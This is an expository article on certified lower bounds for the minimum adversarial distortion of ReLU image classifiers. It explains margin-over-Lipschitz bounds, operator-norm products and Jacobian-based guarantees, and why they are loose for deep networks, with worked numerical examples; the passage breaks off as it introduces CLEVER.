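# Operator-norm and Jacobian lower bounds on adversarial distortion, and why they are loose for deep networks

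## The smallest change that fools a classifier, and what a lower bound guarantees

A neural-network classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and computes a score for each possible class. It predicts the class with the highest score. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered photographs so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference, but AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled the altered pictures as ostriches. They named such inputs adversarial examples.

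A classifier's robustness at an input can be measured by the minimum adversarial distortion, the shortest distance the input must move to change the prediction. Operator-norm and Jacobian bounds prove that this distance is at least some number. If the winning class leads by a known amount and the network's scores can change only so fast, the input must move at least a certain distance to erase the lead. The bounds are valid, but for deep networks trained in the ordinary way they are often a very small fraction of the true distance.

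### Scores, margins and norms

The networks here are feedforward ReLU networks. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive entries and replaces negative ones by zero. The last layer skips the ReLU and outputs the scores. With three weight matrices,

f(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

Let c be the predicted class at x and j another class. The margin g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x) is positive at x, and the decision changes once the margin against some other class reaches zero. With ten classes, there are nine such margins. Each is itself a ReLU network with a single output, obtained by replacing the last weight matrix with its row c minus its row j.

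A norm measures the size of a change δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any pixel, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length. The minimum adversarial distortion at x is the smallest ‖δ‖, in the chosen norm, for which x + δ gets a different prediction. Szegedy and colleagues posed this as an optimisation problem in the ℓ2 norm, for a chosen wrong class, with every pixel of x + δ kept between 0 and 1. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, stated it for any ℓp norm and any wrong class. A lower bound that ignores the pixel limits still holds when they are imposed, because restricting the permitted inputs cannot bring the nearest adversarial one closer.

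Every norm has a dual norm, which measures how much a change of limited size can raise a linear score. Suppose a change δ to the input adds w·δ to the score, and δ has size at most ε. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each pixel can move by ε in the direction that raises the score, so the largest total gain is ε times the ℓ1 norm of w. Under an ℓ1 limit, the largest gain comes from changing only the pixel with the largest absolute weight, and it equals ε times the ℓ∞ norm of w. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. In general, the dual of ℓp is ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and Hölder's inequality guarantees that |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p.

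The size of the smallest change that fools a classifier depends heavily on the norm. Suppose a linear classifier takes 784-pixel images and every weight is 0.01. Removing a margin of 1 takes an ℓ∞ change of about 0.13, an ℓ2 change of about 3.6, or an ℓ1 change of 100, so a bound in one norm can't be meaningfully compared with an attack measured in another.

### Approaching the distance from two sides

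No one knows an efficient general algorithm for computing the minimum adversarial distortion. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given distance is NP-complete. Researchers therefore compute upper and lower bounds on the minimum distortion.

An attack is an algorithm that searches for an adversarial example, usually by following the network's gradient. If it succeeds, the distance from the original input to the example it finds is an upper bound on the smallest change that fools the classifier, because the nearest adversarial example is at most that far away. A failed attack proves nothing, because a better one may succeed.

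A certified lower bound is a number β together with a proof that no change of size less than β alters the decision. The proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, and Hein and Andriushchenko point out that it also covers noise and sensor failure.

Exact solvers can compute the smallest adversarial distortion itself, but they are slow and don't always finish. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used Reluplex, a solver that encodes the network as linear constraints plus special rules for the ReLUs and determines whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance. The search began with the interval between zero and the distance an attack had reached, and halved it until it was shorter than 0.001. The network classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and had fewer than 100 hidden units, yet on the normally trained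 version the solver ran out of time in 52 of 90 searches in the ℓ∞ norm. Six years later, Marro and Lombardi used a newer solver on networks of roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. Their runs took about 45,000 core-hours, and on average the solver failed to reach a proven optimum for 12% of the MNIST images and 16% of those from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

Verification tools can now handle larger networks, mostly by checking whether a network is robust within a given radius instead of computing the smallest adversarial distortion. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a competition in which each task specifies a network, a property such as robustness within a stated radius, and a time limit. The tool must prove the property, refute it, or leave it undecided. A proof of robustness at one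 radius gives a lower bound on the smallest adversarial distortion, and a counterexample gives an upper bound, but neither establishes the exact value. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, uses an exact mixed-integer formulation only for smaller networks.

A lower bound can be correct but uninformative. Zero is a certified lower bound for every classifier at every input, and it needs no computation. A bound just above zero is hardly more useful, because ordinary image files store each pixel in 8 bits. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest possible step is therefore 1/255, about 0.004, and an ℓ∞ bound below that rules out no stored image except the original. For comparison, the average minimum distortion was 0.038, nearly ten such steps, in the searches that Reluplex finished on Carlini and colleagues' normally trained network. A tiny bound is also not evidence that a network is fragile. Szegedy and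 colleagues noted in 2013 that a large upper bound on the network's rate of change does not imply that adversarial examples exist, although a small one guarantees that none lie nearby.

### Margin divided by Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of the margin g limits how fast g can change. It is the smallest L such that |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y. This L is the global constant. Requiring the inequality only for inputs in a ball around one point gives a local constant, which can be much smaller.

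Now suppose that δ changes the decision from c to j, so that g(x + δ) ≤ 0. Then

g(x) ≤ g(x) − g(x + δ),

g(x) − g(x + δ) ≤ L‖δ‖,

and therefore ‖δ‖ ≥ g(x)/L.

If the margin g over a rival class is 3 and its Lipschitz constant L is 6, no change smaller than 0.5 can switch the decision to that class. The smallest such quotient over all rival classes is a lower bound on the change needed to alter the decision. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the argument with a cone formed by two lines through the point (x, g(x)), with slopes +L and −L. The graph of g has to stay between these lines, and the falling line reaches zero at distance g(x)/L from x, so g cannot reach zero at a smaller distance.

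If the constant L is valid only within distance R of x, the guarantee can't extend beyond R, so it is the smaller of g(x)/L and R. Hein and Andriushchenko choose the R that makes this as large as possible. They use a local constant because a good classifier should be nearly flat over large regions and change sharply between classes, and a global constant is determined by the sharp transitions even for inputs far away from them.

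Overestimating L makes the bound smaller but leaves it true, whereas if L is underestimated, the bound is no longer guaranteed to hold. Computing L exactly is infeasible for large networks. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate it in the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm to within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. Practical certificates therefore use upper bounds on L, and much of what follows concerns how far those bounds exceed its true value.

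### Slopes as products of matrices

Two more quantities connect L to the weights. The operator norm of a matrix M is the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector, or the largest value of ‖Mv‖ over vectors v of length at most 1. In the Euclidean norm, it equals the largest singular value of M. The input Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs at x. For the single output g, it reduces to one row, the gradient ∇g(x), and the operator norm of that row is the dual norm of the gradient.

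For a differentiable g, the Lipschitz constant over a ball is the largest dual norm of the gradient in the ball. No larger constant is needed because the change in g from x to x + δ is the integral of ∇g·δ along the straight line between them, and Hölder's inequality limits the integrand to at most the dual norm of the gradient times ‖δ‖. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives this equality in its current textbook form.

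ReLU networks have kinks, where the derivative does not exist. Jordan and Dimakis extended the equality to these networks by using the weighted averages of nearby Jacobians at each kink. Automatic differentiation can return a wrong derivative at such points. For example, the function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch returns 2 at zero. Jordan and Dimakis proved that such errors occur only for a set of weights of measure zero.

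Away from the kinks the Jacobian has a simple form. At a given input each ReLU is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0, and the record of which are on is the activation pattern. Write the pattern of one layer as a diagonal matrix D with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Then ReLU(Wx + b) = D(Wx + b), as Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, write it. As long as the pattern stays the same the network is an affine map, and with three weight matrices its Jacobian is

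J(x) = W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁.

Deeper networks add more factors of the same kind. The weight matrices are fixed, so the slope depends on x only through the zeros and ones in the D's. Replacing each matrix with its operator norm and multiplying gives the operator-norm bound in the next section.

A network with two inputs and two hidden units shows where the bound is exact and where it is loose. Let h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and g = 2h₁ − h₂. At the input (2, 1) both units are on, and the gradient is 2·(1, 1) − (1, −1) = (1, 3), with Euclidean length √10. At (1, 2) the second unit is off and the gradient is (2, 2), with length √8. No other combination of on and off units gives a gradient longer than √10, so that is the global Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm. At (2, 1) the margin is 5, the bound is 5/√10 ≈ 1.58, and the nearest point where g reaches zero is exactly that far away. At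 (1, 2) the margin is 6 and the bound is 6/√10 ≈ 1.90, but the nearest zero is 3/√2 ≈ 2.12 away. The bound is too small here because it divides the margin by √10, although the slope along the shortest path to zero is only √8.

### The looseness factor

The looseness factor is the true minimum distortion divided by the certified lower bound. It is 1 when the bound is exact. In the small example, it is 1 at the first input and about 1.12 at the second. Hein and Andriushchenko note that it is always 1 for a linear classifier, because the gradient is the same everywhere and the margin divided by the gradient's dual norm is the exact distance to the boundary, ignoring pixel limits. The looseness therefore comes from nonlinearity and from the shortcuts used to bound the slope, rather than from dividing a margin by a slope.

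Any fast method must be somewhat loose in the worst case. In *Towards Fast Computation*, Weng and colleagues proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio better than roughly ln n for the ℓ1 norm, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9. The theorem concerns the hardest possible networks, so it does not determine how loose a given bound will be on a network trained to read digits.

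The true minimum distortion is unknown for most networks of interest, so researchers usually substitute the smallest distortion that an attack found. This is an upper bound on the minimum, so its ratio to the lower bound can only overstate how loose the lower bound is. Studies with exact solvers have measured how far attacks are from the true minimum. Carlini and colleagues found that their attack was within about 12% of the optimum on average in the ℓ∞ norm, but in many instances the true minimum was 30% or 40% lower than the distortion the attack found. At 40%, the computed looseness would be too high by a factor of about 1.7. Marro and Lombardi took the best result from a pool of seven attacks and found that it was too high by 4% on average for MNIST and 2% for CIFAR-10.

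Those averages leave out most of the cases that the solver could not finish, and these may well be harder for attacks too. Still, an error of this size makes little difference to a hundredfold gap, though it would matter a good deal for a twofold one. We don't know whether attacks come as close to the exact value on large networks, because that value isn't available for them.

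## The bound from the product of weight-matrix norms

The oldest certificate of this kind bounds a network's Lipschitz constant by bounding each layer separately. Szegedy and colleagues derived it in the paper that introduced adversarial examples. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018), Scaman and Virmaux credit them with the first upper bound on a neural network's Lipschitz constant and prove that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with only two weight matrices.

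### From one layer to the whole network

Before the ReLU is applied, a single layer ReLU(Wx + b) gives Wx + b at input x and W(x + δ) + b at input x + δ. The bias cancels when we subtract, which leaves Wδ. By the definition of the operator norm, ‖Wδ‖ is at most ‖W‖‖δ‖.

The ReLU can't make this difference larger. If two numbers s and t are both positive, the ReLU leaves the gap between them alone. If both are negative, they both become zero and the gap disappears. If one is positive and the other negative, the negative one moves up to zero and the gap shrinks. So |ReLU(s) − ReLU(t)| is never more than |s − t|, and since this is true of every entry of a vector, it is true of the vector's size in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. For the whole layer,

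‖ReLU(W(x + δ) + b) − ReLU(Wx + b)‖ ≤ ‖W‖ ‖δ‖.

The change in the first layer's output is the change in the second layer's input. If the first layer can at most triple a change and the second can at most double it, the two together can enlarge it at most sixfold. Continuing through K layers gives

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖W_K‖ ··· ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖ ‖δ‖.

The product of the norms is therefore an upper bound on the network's global Lipschitz constant. The Jacobian formula W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ gives the same bound, because a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones has an operator norm of at most 1. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) point out in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* that the product need not be the smallest valid constant for the network, even when each factor is the smallest for its own layer.

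### From a vector of scores to a margin

Szegedy and colleagues derived this constant but did not convert it into a distance. The conversion takes one more step because f is a vector of scores and the margin is the difference between two of them.

If the score vector moves by a Euclidean distance r, the lead of class c over class j can shrink by as much as √2 r. This happens when the score of c falls by r/√2 and the score of j rises by r/√2. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used this argument to prove that no input change with ℓ2 norm smaller than the margin divided by √2 L can alter the prediction, where L is any upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the score vector. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, gives the factor for a general ℓp norm as 2^(1−1/p), which equals 1 for ℓ1, √2 for ℓ2 and 2 for ℓ∞.

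The factor disappears if we bound the margin directly, with the single row w_c − w_j as the last weight matrix:

‖δ‖₂ ≥ g(x) / (‖w_c − w_j‖₂ ‖W_{K−1}‖₂ ··· ‖W₁‖₂).

This is the operator-norm bound in its usual ℓ2 form. It is never worse than the version with √2, and it can be better by a factor much larger than √2, because subtracting the two rows cancels whatever they have in common. For instance, if the last layer has the rows (3, 1) and (3, −1), its operator norm is √18 ≈ 4.24, and multiplying by √2 gives 6. The difference between the rows is (0, 2), which has length 2, so the certified distance is three times as large. This form requires a separate quotient for each rival class, but only the last factor changes between classes. Tsuzuku and colleagues used it to compute the certified distances in their experiments.

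### The operator norm in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞

The same derivation works in all three norms, provided that every layer uses the same one. Gouk and colleagues list the formulas.

For a unit-norm input in the ℓ∞ norm, each entry can be anywhere from -1 to 1. An output entry is largest when every input is ±1 with the same sign as the corresponding weight, and it then equals the sum of the absolute weights in its row. The operator norm is the largest such row sum. In the ℓ1 norm, the absolute values of the inputs add up to at most 1, and the output norm is largest when one input is 1 and the rest are 0. The output is then one column of the matrix, so the operator norm is the largest column sum of absolute weights. Both norms can be computed in a single pass over the matrix.

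The ℓ2 operator norm of W is its largest singular value, which is usually found with the power method. The method starts with a random vector v, then repeatedly replaces v with WᵀWv and rescales it to length 1. Each step enlarges the component of v in the direction that W stretches most, relative to the other components, so v turns towards that direction and ‖Wv‖ approaches the norm.

The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 2) has column sums 1 and 4 and row sums 3 and 2, so its operator norm is 4 in ℓ1 and 3 in ℓ∞. Its operator norm in ℓ2 is about 2.92.

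### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(3x₁ − 6), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ + 2), g = h₁ + 3h₂ − 3.

Here g is the margin over the only other class, so the bound needs no factor of √2. At the input (0, 0), the first unit receives −6 and is off, the second receives 2 and is on, and the margin is 0 + 6 − 3 = 3.

The decision changes once h₁ + 3h₂ is at most 3. Since h₁ is never negative, this requires h₂ to be at most 1, so x₂ has to fall to −1 or below. Moving x₂ by 1 and leaving x₁ alone is enough, because g is zero at (0, −1). Since this move changes only one coordinate, the true minimum distortion is 1 in all three norms.

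The bound uses the operator norms of the two weight matrices. The first matrix has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and its operator norm is 3 in all three norms. The second is the single row (1, 3). Its operator norm is the larger entry in ℓ1, the Euclidean length in ℓ2, and the sum of the entries in ℓ∞.

| Norm | First layer | Second layer | Product | Bound (3 ÷ product) | True distortion | Looseness factor |
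|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0.333 | 1 | 3 |
| ℓ2 | 3 | √10 ≈ 3.16 | 9.49 | 0.316 | 1 | 3.16 |
| ℓ∞ | 3 | 4 | 12 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |

In each norm, the bound is valid but between a quarter and a third of the smallest adversarial distortion, even though the network has only two layers and two hidden units. The gap comes partly from multiplying the norms of the two weight matrices and partly from including the weights of the first hidden unit, which is inactive at this input.

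### Convolutional layers

Image classifiers usually contain convolutional layers as well as plain weight matrices. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input, and each output channel sums the results of one filter per input channel. This operation is linear, so a matrix can represent it, but the matrix is enormous. For example, a layer with 3 × 3 filters that takes 64 channels of 32 × 32 values and returns the same number has 36,864 weights, while its full matrix has about 4.3 billion entries.

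The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms can be computed without the full matrix. Gouk and colleagues observed that if the image wraps around at its edges, each filter weight appears exactly once in every row and every column of the block that belongs to that filter. The ℓ∞ norm is then the largest sum of the absolute values of all the weights that feed a single output channel. The ℓ1 norm is the largest sum of the absolute values of all the weights that read from a single input channel. If the layer pads the image with zeros, some weights drop out near the border, so these formulas may overestimate the norms but never underestimate them, and the resulting lower bound on distortion remains valid.

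Szegedy and colleagues used the Fourier transform to compute a convolutional layer's ℓ2 operator norm. A convolution acts on each spatial frequency separately, so the layer's matrix splits into one small matrix per frequency, with a row for each output channel and a column for each input channel. The layer's norm is the largest singular value among these matrices. When the filter moves Δ pixels at a time, groups of Δ² frequencies mix, and each small matrix has Δ² times as many columns. AlexNet's first layer has 3 input channels, 96 output channels and steps of 4 pixels, so its small matrices are 96 × 48.

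The power method also works without the full matrix. Gouk and colleagues multiply by W by running the convolution forwards, and by Wᵀ by running the transposed convolution that deep-learning software already uses for backpropagation. These operations account for padding and stride automatically. Scaman and Virmaux, like Tsuzuku and colleagues, use automatic differentiation instead of the transposed convolution. For a linear layer with matrix W, the gradient of ½‖Wv‖² with respect to v is WᵀWv, so the same few lines of code work for any linear layer.

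The power method approaches the norm from below, so stopping early underestimates it, and the resulting lower bound on distortion may be too large to be valid. Tsuzuku and colleagues correct for this by adding an error term, computed from how much the estimate changed in the last step. For one random starting vector, their theorem guarantees only about a 20% chance that the corrected value is large enough. Taking the largest corrected value from 128 random starts reduces the chance of failure to below one in a trillion. If the layer is small enough, a full singular value decomposition avoids the problem.

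Flattening a convolutional layer's filters into a matrix with one row per output channel and computing that matrix's norm can underestimate the layer's norm, which makes the certified distortion too large. Gouk and colleagues criticise earlier work for doing this. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved that the layer's true ℓ2 norm is at least the norm of the flattened matrix and at most √n times as large, where n depends on the filter size, the input size and the stride. For example, a 3 × 3 averaging filter, with all nine weights equal to 1/9, flattens to a vector of length 1/3. When the edges wrap around, the layer's norm is exactly 1, which a uniform image attains because the filter leaves it unchanged. With five such layers, the product of the flattened norms would be too small by a factor of 3⁵ = 243, making the certificate worthless.

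### Other layers

The product rule uses a Lipschitz constant for every operation in the network. For many activation functions other than the ReLU, this constant is at most 1, so the formula does not change. Scaman and Virmaux include the sigmoid among these, which gives a valid bound, but Luo shows that the sigmoid's true constant is 1/4, so the product can be four times smaller for each sigmoid layer. For GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, Luo obtains a constant of about 1.13. Omitting this constant for a network with twelve GELU layers would make the product too small by a factor of about 4.3.

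Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window of the image, can expand ℓ2 distances when the windows overlap. One value can then be the largest in several windows, so a change to it appears several times in the output. Szegedy and colleagues argued that max-pooling never expands distances because it only selects some of its inputs, but in the ℓ2 norm this is right only if the windows don't overlap. Tsuzuku and colleagues give the correct ℓ2 factor as √n, where n is the largest number of windows that share a value. With 3 × 3 windows placed two pixels apart, a value can lie in four windows, so the factor is 2. The ℓ∞ norm needs no correction, since repeating a change does not make the largest change any larger.

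After training, batch normalisation rescales each channel by a fixed amount, so Tsuzuku and colleagues merge it with the adjacent convolution and compute a single norm for the pair. A residual block adds its input to the output of its layers. The Lipschitz constants of these two paths add, so Gouk and colleagues bound the block's constant by 1 plus the product of the norms inside it. The bound grows quickly with depth, reaching 2¹⁰ = 1,024 after ten blocks even when the product of norms inside each block is only 1.

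For transformers, the method can fail to give any finite bound. According to Luo's review, standard dot-product self-attention, which combines information from different positions in a sequence, has no finite global Lipschitz constant because its slope grows with the size of its input. A finite bound exists only if the size of the input is limited.

### AlexNet's layer norms

Szegedy and colleagues applied their formulas to the eight weight layers of AlexNet. They obtained upper bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. They noted that instability can appear as early as the first layer, which may enlarge a change in the input almost threefold.

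Each of these numbers is unremarkable alone, but their product is about 793,000, excluding the pooling and normalisation layers. If the winning class led by 10 and pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, the version of the bound with √2 would certify an ℓ2 distance of about 0.000009. Changing one colour value of one pixel by a single 8-bit step moves the image more than 400 times that distance.

As Szegedy and colleagues caution, the adversarial images are evidence that AlexNet is fragile, but the size of this product is not. To see why, we can replace the first hidden unit of the small network above with h₁ = ReLU(300x₁ − 600), which still switches on at x₁ = 2 but rises a hundred times as steeply. At (0, 0) the margin is still 3 and the nearest change of decision is still at distance 1, but the ℓ2 bound falls from 0.316 to 0.00316.

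The norms are also of little use without the margin. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 100 makes both the Lipschitz constant and every margin 100 times larger, so the predictions and certified distances don't change. Tsuzuku and colleagues make this point against training methods that limit the Lipschitz constant without accounting for the margin.

### Why the bound is attractive anyway

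Weng and colleagues describe the product bound as usually too loose to be useful in practice, and few researchers would dispute this for ordinarily trained networks. It has stayed in use because it takes little computation. The norms depend only on the weights, so they are computed once and reused for every input. Certifying an image then takes only the forward pass that classifies it and one division per rival class, whereas an exact solver has to start a new search for each image.

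The guarantee also doesn't require the correct label, since it concerns changes to whatever the network predicted. Tsuzuku and colleagues suggest using it while a system is running. If an image has a large certified distance, only a large change could have altered the prediction, so a lightweight tampering detector is enough. The system can reserve more computationally intensive checks for other images.

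The bound also has a gradient with respect to the weights. If u and v are the unit vectors for which Wv equals the largest singular value times u, the gradient of that singular value is the matrix uvᵀ, as Scaman and Virmaux note. Each entry of uvᵀ is the rate at which the norm changes as the corresponding weight increases, so gradient descent can lower the norms while it raises the margins. Weights change only slightly between training steps, so the vector from the previous step is still nearly correct and one power iteration per step is enough to update it. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimate that this adds roughly as much computation as one more image in each training batch. Szegedy and colleagues had already proposed penalising the layer norms in 2013. Networks trained using the bound can have far tighter certificates than AlexNet's.

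## Bounds from the input Jacobian

A product of operator norms is the same for every input, even one where most of the steep units are off. The input Jacobian describes the slope at one input. For a single margin g, it is the gradient ∇g(x), which one backward pass computes. Researchers have turned this gradient into a distance in several ways, and although the formulas look almost alike, some give guarantees and others give only estimates.

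### The slope at the input itself

The simplest calculation divides the margin by the dual norm of the gradient at x:

g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖_q.

This is exact for a linear classifier. In a nonlinear network the slope changes on the way to the decision boundary, so the quotient is only a first-order estimate, and it can be larger than the true minimum distortion. A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show this:

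h₁ = ReLU(x + 1), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), g = 5 − h₁ − 9h₂.

At x = 0 the first unit is on and the second is off. The margin is 4 and the slope is −1, so the estimate is 4. When x passes 1, the second unit switches on and the slope becomes −10, so the margin falls from 3 at x = 1 to zero at x = 1.3. Decreasing x never lowers the margin, so the true minimum distortion is 1.3 and the estimate is about three times too large. At x = −2 both units are off and the gradient is zero, so the estimate is infinite, although the boundary is only 3.3 away.

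The same linear approximation is valid in an attack. Hein and Andriushchenko use it to find the smallest change that would remove the margin if the classifier were linear, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. In the ℓ2 norm, each pixel moves in proportion to its entry in the gradient and stops if it reaches 0 or 1. This change may not alter the decision of a nonlinear classifier, so they adjust the target score change by binary search until the altered image lies on the actual decision boundary. The size of the resulting change is an upper bound on the minimum distortion.

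### The steepest slope in a ball

To get a guarantee, we need the largest gradient norm anywhere the input might go. For a rival class j, let M_j(R) be the maximum of ‖∇f_c(y) − ∇f_j(y)‖_q over all inputs y within ℓp distance R of x. Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem applies to any classifier whose scores are continuously differentiable. It states that the decision cannot change within distance α of x, where

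α = max_{R>0} min { min_{j≠c} (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / M_j(R), R }.

The R at the end of the formula caps the guarantee, because M_j(R) limits the slope only inside the ball of radius R. In the one-input network at x = 0, the steepest slope within any radius up to 1 is 1. The quotient is then 4, the same false value as before, but the cap reduces the guarantee to R. For any larger radius, the steepest slope is 10 and the quotient drops to 0.4. The best choice is therefore R = 1, which certifies a distance of 1, compared with 0.4 from the global constant of 10. This is still less than the true distance of 1.3, even though every slope in the calculation is exact.

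As R grows, the steepest slope can only increase, so the quotient falls while the cap rises. The best radius is where the two are equal, which Hein and Andriushchenko find by binary search. They also note that the maximum need only be taken over the permitted images in the ball, which can lower the slope and improve the guarantee.

Computing M_j(R) is the hard part, because it is a maximum over a ball with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Hein and Andriushchenko replaced it with an upper bound that they could compute for networks with one hidden layer, in the ℓ2 norm. Let u_r be the input weights of hidden unit r, let a_r be its output weight for class c minus its output weight for class j, and let σ′ be the slope of the activation function. Then

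‖∇g(y)‖₂² = Σ_r Σ_m a_r a_m (u_r·u_m) σ′(u_r·y) σ′(u_m·y).

Only the two slopes at the end depend on y. When y is within distance R of x, u_r·y is within R‖u_r‖₂ of u_r·x. If σ′ is increasing, the unit's slope is therefore smallest at the lower end of that range and largest at the upper end. The bound is the square root of the sum of the terms, with the largest slopes used in terms with positive coefficients and the smallest in terms with negative coefficients.

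The ReLU has a kink at zero, so it does not meet the theorem's differentiability condition. Hein and Andriushchenko instead used softplus, a smooth approximation of the ReLU whose slope rises from 0 to 1. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng and colleagues extended the theorem to ReLU networks using one-sided derivatives, which exist even at the kink.

The main difficulty was depth, because a unit's slope in a deeper network depends on the outputs of the units before it. Hein and Andriushchenko found that they would have to treat almost every path through the network separately. A network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each has about a million paths through its hidden units, so a sum over pairs of paths would have about a trillion terms.

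Even for one hidden layer, the bound overestimates the slope because it treats each pair of units separately. The same unit can enter one term with its largest slope and another with its smallest, although it has only one slope at any given input. Hein and Andriushchenko made a similar term-by-term calculation for kernel classifiers, which score an image by its similarity to the training images, and they describe the result as not very tight.

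Hein and Andriushchenko's local guarantee was better than the operator-norm bound in every comparison they made. On networks with 1,024 hidden units trained without regularisation, the operator-norm guarantee averaged 69% of the local one for MNIST and 22% for CIFAR-10. With dropout, which randomly disables units during training, the CIFAR-10 figure fell to 13%. They concluded that global constants would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks, which was a reasonable extrapolation from experiments with only one hidden layer.

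### Limiting how fast the slope changes

A certificate needs the gradient only at x if we also know how quickly the gradient can change, which is measured by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) derives such a guarantee for twice-differentiable classifiers. The paper is a follow-up to CLEVER, a robustness score discussed below.

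In the ℓ2 norm, let b be the length of ∇g(x), and let a be the largest operator norm of the Hessian within distance R of x. After the input has moved a distance r, the slope is at most b + ar, so the margin has fallen by at most br + ½ar². The margin can't reach zero before this expression equals g(x), which happens at

r = (−b + √(b² + 2a·g(x))) / a.

The guarantee is the smaller of r and R. With a margin g(x) of 4, a slope b of 1 and a curvature limit a of 1, r is 2, half the first-order estimate g(x)/b of 4. As a approaches zero, r approaches the first-order estimate.

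This works for activations such as tanh, sigmoid and softplus. It doesn't work for the ReLU, because the gradient jumps when a unit switches on, as it does at x = 1 in the small network, and no finite a is large enough to bound a jump. Weng and colleagues estimated a from random samples in their experiments, so the distances they reported are not certified. Singla and Feizi (2020) showed in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* that a proven bound on the Hessian's eigenvalues gives an efficiently computable ℓ2 certificate for networks with differentiable activations.

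### Working backwards from the output

In *Lower bounds on the robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Peck, Roels and colleagues (2017) proposed a method that covers deep convolutional networks. It starts with the output change needed to switch the prediction, then computes a lower bound on the change in the last layer's input that could produce it. That bound becomes the required output change for the previous layer, and the calculation continues back to the image. The method has separate rules for softmax layers, which turn scores into probabilities, and for fully connected, convolutional and pooling layers.

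The simplest rule of this kind comes from the operator norm. If a layer multiplies its input by W, an output change of size r requires an input change of at least r/‖W‖. Using only this rule would give the operator-norm bound again, because dividing by the norms one at a time is the same as dividing by their product. A backward pass is therefore tighter than a forward one only if it uses better rules for individual layers. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2017) similarly describes the work of Peck and colleagues as a way to bound how much each type of layer can expand the norm of a change.

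The method is fast. According to Peck and colleagues, its running time per image grows at most linearly with the number of parameters and hyperparameters. They suggest using the bounds to choose among trained classifiers when robustness matters.

*Lower bounds on the robustness to adversarial perturbations* tested its bounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found no adversarial example closer than its certified distance. This is a useful check on the proofs and the code, but a bound of zero would also have passed, so the gap between the bounds and the distortions found by attacks is more informative. In the paper's conference reviews, one reviewer's main criticism was that this gap was several orders of magnitude for the smallest adversarial changes found with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a simple attack that changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the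 gradient.

The reviewer offered two possible explanations. The bounds for the individual layers might be too loose, or FGSM might find adversarial examples much farther away than the nearest ones. To test the second possibility, the reviewer recommended stronger attacks such as L-BFGS and DeepFool. They also asked for the ratio of the attack distance to the lower bound for each image, because separate histograms of the two distances were hard to compare.

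Measurements on other networks suggest that the attack alone can't explain a gap of several orders of magnitude. Weng and colleagues ran iterated FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, a stronger method that minimises the size of the change, on eight MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. When the attacks had no fixed target class, the average ℓ2 distortion from iterated FGSM was roughly three to four times that from CW. The original FGSM takes only one step and could overshoot by more. But if the factor was similar for Peck and colleagues' networks, most of the gap would still come from the looseness of the bounds.

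### CLEVER

Weng and colleagues used Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem but estimated the steepest slope in the ball instead of bounding it. Their score, CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), works for networks as large as ImageNet classifiers.

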